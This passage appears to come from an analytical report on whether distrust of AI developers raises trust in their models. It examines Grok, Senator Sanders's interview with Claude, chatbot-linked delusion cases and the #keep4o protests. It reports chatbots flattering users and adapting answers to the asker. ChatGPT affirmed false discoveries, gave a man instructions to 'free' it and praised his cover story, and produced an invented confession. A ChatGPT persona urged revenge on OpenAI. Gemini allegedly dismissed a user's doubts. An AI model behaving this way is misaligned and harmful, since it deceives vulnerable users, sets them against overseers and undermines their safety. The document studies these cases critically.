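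Grok attracted different admirers as its answers changed. In the spring, its answers annoyed many of Trump's supporters. In July, the founder of a social network popular with extremists wrote that "incredible things are happening". xAI was the developer both times, so people may have liked Grok's answers because they agreed with them. In the spring, a critic of Musk could have welcomed Grok's replies both because they distrusted its owner and because they shared the views it expressed, and public reactions can't show which mattered more. None of these reports measured whether anyone trusted Grok more because they distrusted xAI.

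In August, X briefly suspended Grok's account. VICE reports that when users asked why, Grok gave several conflicting explanations. One was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Others were bugs, user complaints and a July update. After the account was restored, Grok accused Musk and xAI of "censoring me". Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

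Musk was probably right about that. A model has no access to a social network's moderation records unless someone provides them, and the conflicting explanations look like guesses. But "dumb error" explains little, and X could have had a reason it preferred not to give. VICE suggested that if Grok ever turned out to be sentient, this would be an example of an AI rebelling against a creator who wanted to make it hateful, but Grok had been praising Hitler only a month earlier.

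### Senator Sanders interviews Claude

Bernie Sanders, an American senator who wants to halt construction of new AI data centres, published a nine-minute video interview with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 19 March 2026. According to IBTimes UK, he asked how AI companies collect personal data. Claude described how companies combine people's browsing history, location and purchases into detailed profiles, and said that most people agree to this without reading the terms. Claude replied "Money, Senator" when Sanders asked why companies collect the data.

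Sanders then asked about a moratorium on new data centres. Claude said there were real trade-offs and that stricter rules on data might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent such rules, and asked again. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator." It said it had been naive and called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

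Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* calls this sycophancy and says the video had over two million views. The charge is a little too simple, because Sanders had given Claude a reason as well as pressure, and people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. The reason had some basis. IBTimes UK reports that in August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political group opposed to strict AI regulation.

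However, companies with enough influence to block rules on data might well be able to block a moratorium too. Claude had raised trade-offs in its first answer, but in the second it accepted the senator's conclusion without mentioning this obvious problem.

Two informal tests suggest that Claude was adapting to the person asking. Gizmodo describes a user who asked Claude about data collection, first posing as Sanders and then as Trump. Claude told "Sanders" that the collection was vast and told "Trump" that it was mostly harmless. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, told Claude that he wanted to show how silly the senator's interview was, then interviewed it himself. Claude agreed that the senator's questions had been leading and that it had given in to pressure. Masnick says neither interview is worth anything as evidence. It is unclear whether Sanders's team had given Claude any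 instructions beforehand.

Others defended what Claude had said about data. Gizmodo acknowledged that Sanders had not uncovered Anthropic's secrets, but said he was confirming what many people already know about how companies collect data and make money from it. In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues". One of his readers replied that Claude knew it was talking to Sanders, and asked what it would have said to someone equally prominent on the other side of politics.

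Much of what Claude said about data collection in the interview was accurate and well documented, so anyone can check it without trusting Claude. But Techdirt notes that the description fits data brokers and advertising companies much better than Anthropic, which charges for access to its models and doesn't sell users' data to advertisers. Claude therefore criticized its own developer less than many viewers probably thought. Viewers could easily apply its claims about "companies" to Anthropic without noticing, because the chatbot making them was an AI company's product.

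Sanders distrusted AI companies long before the interview, so the events in his case are at least in the right order for a reversal. But the reports don't show that this distrust made him trust Claude more. He may have thought viewers would find criticism of the industry more striking if it came from one of its own products. Gizmodo expects a similar episode in Congress, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might one day have to say whether his company's model was giving bad information or being more open than he had been.

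### Private conversations that turned against the developer

In several private cases, people formed intense beliefs about a chatbot and came to see its developer as a threat. These could be cases of distrust in a developer increasing trust in its model only if the distrust came first. Individual cases can show the order in which someone's beliefs changed, especially when chat logs survive, but not how common that order is. They also seldom show what caused an illness.

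The cases are also highly selected, because reporters hear about people through families, lawyers and support groups, usually after something has gone badly wrong. Someone like Dana, who believes one confession and goes on with her day, would not make the news. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a support group, the Human Line, with about 200 members. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT, or what any of them think of OpenAI.

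One member of the group, an American technology worker who asked reporters to call him James, had been discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James was shocked when ChatGPT remembered their earlier chats without his help. He didn't know that OpenAI had expanded the chatbot's memory. He had already considered that an AI might be sentient, and now he decided that he had to free ChatGPT.

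James spent about $900 on a computer that he hoped would house the chatbot. He kept the plan secret from OpenAI because, as he told NPR, "if they found out, they could shut it down". He feared the company because he believed that the chatbot was alive and that OpenAI was holding it captive. ChatGPT gave him technical instructions and praised the cover story he had told his wife. He now thinks their earlier conversation about sentient AI led it to play a role.

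James stopped believing this when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. Brooks had asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and over the next three weeks it convinced him that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He also believed that the mathematics had made the chatbot sentient and allowed it to "operate outside of its rules". This resembles the idea that a model can escape its developer, but Brooks came to it after the supposed discovery, and there is no sign that distrust of OpenAI led him to it.

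Brooks asked ChatGPT several times whether any of this was real, and it kept saying yes. He then asked Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that the claims were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it admitted after a few tries that the story was false. The admission was correct, but pressure could also have led ChatGPT to make a false one. Gemini's answer and the fact that no expert had confirmed the discovery were better reasons to believe the story was false. Brooks later sued OpenAI and called companies that make such chatbots reckless. By then, he distrusted both the model and its developer, as ordinary trust transfer would predict.

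ChatGPT also produced a confession for Eugene Torres, an accountant whose story appeared in The New York Times in June 2025. Raw Story's *You were supposed to break*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says that he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking whether reality might be a simulation. At one point, ChatGPT encouraged him to risk his life to prove that he could bend reality. When he demanded the truth, it replied, "You were supposed to break." It claimed that it had done the same to twelve other people, and that he was the first to survive and demand reform.

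The confession makes ChatGPT sound monstrous, so it looks like a statement against interest, but it also flattered Torres by giving him a unique mission to protect others. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that the chatbot was "still being sycophantic". Torres had become suspicious of the chatbot's flattery, not of OpenAI. The report contains no evidence that the twelve other victims existed.

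Some users contacted reporters about their supposed discoveries because ChatGPT suggested doing so. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, says ChatGPT repeatedly advised people caught up in conspiracy thinking or distress to contact her. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, it described her as "empathetic" and as someone who might take the truth behind their story seriously. A user who received this advice might understandably have felt like a whistleblower. The advice also affects the evidence, because it helped determine which cases reached a journalist.

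A persona accused its developer most directly in the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man from Florida who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. His father told WPTV (*Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*) that Taylor had been using AI to write a novel about elite corporations that took over the world through AI. Taylor then tried to develop an AI with something like a human soul, and Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* reports that he also learned to get around safeguards. ChatGPT began to write as a persona named Juliet, whom he came to love.

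In April 2025, Juliet, a ChatGPT persona, told Taylor that "they" were killing her and asked him to take revenge. Taylor believed OpenAI had killed her because she had revealed her powers. He grieved and talked of violence against the company's executives, and ChatGPT told him he was right to be angry. He had stopped taking his medication without his father's knowledge. After an argument at home, his father called the police, who shot and killed Taylor when he charged at them with a knife.

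Of the people described here, only Taylor showed any hint of earlier suspicion, in his novel. But people write about evil corporations for many reasons, and the reports don't say what he thought of OpenAI at the time. He loved the persona before he came to believe that OpenAI had killed it, and he had read in its messages that it was being killed. The chatbot may have been continuing a story whose themes he had supplied. His illness makes it impossible to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

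A lawsuit against Google makes a similar accusation about Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father sued the company the following March. The family's lawyer said Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce and to talk about video games (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). He came to believe it was conscious and trapped.

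ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports a lawsuit's allegation that Gemini convinced Gavalas he had been chosen to free it from "digital captivity". According to TIME, Gemini also allegedly described a mission against Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. IBTimes UK reports that when Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly treated his doubt as a psychological symptom, which would have discouraged questioning that might have protected him.

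These are one side's claims in a court case. Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The company has asked for the case to be dismissed, and the judge had not yet ruled when Court Watch reported on it. If the allegations are accurate, Gavalas already trusted Gemini when it suggested that Google's chief executive was an enemy. None of these reports mentions any earlier distrust of Google.

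The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, would be misleading evidence for the reversal. According to a lawsuit described by Fortune (2025), ChatGPT had affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him. It also told him that he had "awakened" it. As far as these reports show, he suspected his mother and others around him, not OpenAI.

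Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told CNN in August 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis had become worse partly because they talked to chatbots. To learn whether distrust of the developer made such patients trust the model more, clinicians would have to ask them what they thought of the developer before and after they became attached to the model.

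### The protests over GPT-4o

The protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o involved many more people who trusted a model while feeling betrayed by its developer. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it within days, after users objected. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026. Users protested both times under the hashtag #keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that GPT-4o meant "continuity, trust, and healing for thousands of us". Another told Sam Altman that removing it was a "really great way to lose our trust forever".

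The second post suggests the order of events, because a company can lose someone's trust only if it had some to begin with. These users came to value GPT-4o while OpenAI was providing it, and turned against the company when it took the model away. Their distrust of OpenAI can't explain why they became attached to the model, though it might have strengthened the attachment afterwards.

Lai found that anger about losing the choice of model was linked to demands for users' rights. Among the 31 posts that described the change in strongly coercive terms, such as "forced", 52 per cent also demanded rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. This resembles reactance, but 31 posts are too few for a firm conclusion, and all 1,482 posts in the study came from just 381 accounts.

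*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and uses 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 23,000 of the posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table shows how common each main reason was among these posts. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
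| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

The most common reason combines trust with emotional support, a sense of safety and the pain of losing a relationship. Someone who felt safe with GPT-4o did not necessarily believe its answers about medicine or history, or think it knew OpenAI's secrets.

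The same posts often expressed dissatisfaction with OpenAI. The most common theme overall, at 15.3 per cent, was how the company had responded and whether users could trust it. About a fifth of the posts that made specific demands opposed changes to the model's behaviour, for example through safety mechanisms. As in the suppressed-truth belief, users thought the company was holding a model back, but the complaints Wu describes were about a loss of ability, warmth or natural conversation, not hidden facts.

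The classification could have missed posts about hidden facts, because it had no category for them and left 22.8 per cent of usable posts without a theme. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, sorted the posts. The checks so far cover only the reasons, in a sample of 200 posts that one person and five models classified. For the category that includes trust, the person agreed with the majority of the models reasonably well but far from perfectly (a score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

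The users were right that OpenAI sometimes changed which model was answering. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. A reply that felt like a colder speaker interrupting might therefore have come from a different model. But both models belonged to OpenAI, so the switch did not mean that GPT-4o was speaking independently of the company.

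*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of GPT models, interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that later models were less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A model could turn users against its developer in this way without ever accusing the company of anything. But many protesters objected to being portrayed as addicted or delusional, and some had practical reasons for protesting, such as work that depended on the model.

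The protests also show that people can judge two models from one company very differently. Many who loved GPT-4o disliked GPT-5, so their opinion of OpenAI alone can't explain their opinion of either model. In about 42 per cent of the posts with demands, users asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o, while in only 3.5 per cent they asked for long-term preservation or a way to use it independently.

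In November 2025, an OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. Users who saw the post had a reason to think that the company and the model were on opposite sides, and balance theory predicts that distrust of the company would then increase trust in the model. Neither Lai nor Wu examined whether such remarks made anyone trust GPT-4o's answers more.
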